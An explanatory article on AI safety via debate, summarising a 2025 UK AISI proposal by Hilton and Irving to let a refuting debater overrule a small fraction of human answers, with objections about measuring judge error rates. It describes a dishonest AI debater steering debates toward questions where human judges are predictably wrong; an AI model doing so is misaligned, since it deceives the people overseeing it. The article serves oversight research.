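Better judges and critics reduce errors but won't eliminate them. In a 2025 post for UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, Hilton and Irving proposed changing the rules of debate so that an honest result doesn't depend on perfect judges. Their proposal builds on theoretical versions of debate that divide a large question into many small ones and ask people to answer only some of them. If people are predictably wrong about some of the small questions, a dishonest debater can steer the debate toward those questions.

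Hilton and Irving assume that such errors are rare, but not that anyone knows where they are. If H is the human answer to a question x, and μ describes how often each question comes up, the assumption is

P(H(x) is wrong) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ

where ε is a small fraction such as 1%. This allows systematic errors as well as random ones. People could be wrong every time about some kind of question, as long as such questions make up no more than 1% of the total.

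Under the new rule, Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may choose up to a fraction ε of the questions and replace the human answers to them with anything he likes. Alice wins only if her argument still holds with the replaced answers.

If Alice's claim is false and she is relying on human mistakes, Bob can correct them, because all of those mistakes are assumed to fit into a set small enough for him to choose. If her claim is true, she needs an argument that does not depend on any small set of human answers. For example, if her case that a drug prevents heart attacks rests on one human verdict about one trial, Bob can overturn that verdict. She can still win if her case rests on several kinds of evidence and he can't overrule the answers about all of them. The drawback is that some true claims will lose because no argument for them is robust enough.

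Bob could not list every question on which he wants to overrule the human answer, because there are far too many. Hilton and Irving suggest saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking it, separately for each question, whether to overrule. Sampling questions from μ would show whether the copy overrules too often. The guarantee also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Hilton and Irving are unsure how much of it would hold if that power were limited to realistic levels.

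The hardest part is deciding which questions to include when measuring how often people are wrong. People might be wrong about only one in a thousand of the questions they normally meet, but debaters trained to win could ask mostly those questions. A developer could instead measure errors on the questions that trained debaters actually ask, which are easy to record. But people might be wrong about many of those, and then the assumption fails.

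A commenter on the post raised two further objections. First, nobody can check the value of ε on questions without known answers. Second, all the questions about a single topic may be a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob could overrule every human answer about, say, one blood protein, and Alice could never prove anything about it.

One suggestion in reply to the first objection is to pay teams of experts to spend longer on a sample of the questions and compare their answers with the ordinary ones. Even if 300 sampled answers all proved correct, we could be 95% confident only that people are wrong less than about 1% of the time. Another is to raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. This would find the largest error rate the system can tolerate, but it would not show that people's real error rate is below that.

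In the main experiments on debate, human judges were wrong 12% to 42% of the time. They were judging whole debates, and people may do much better on the small questions that remain after a long debate has narrowed the dispute. Nobody seems to have measured how often people get these small questions wrong when the debaters have trained to find the ones that fool them.
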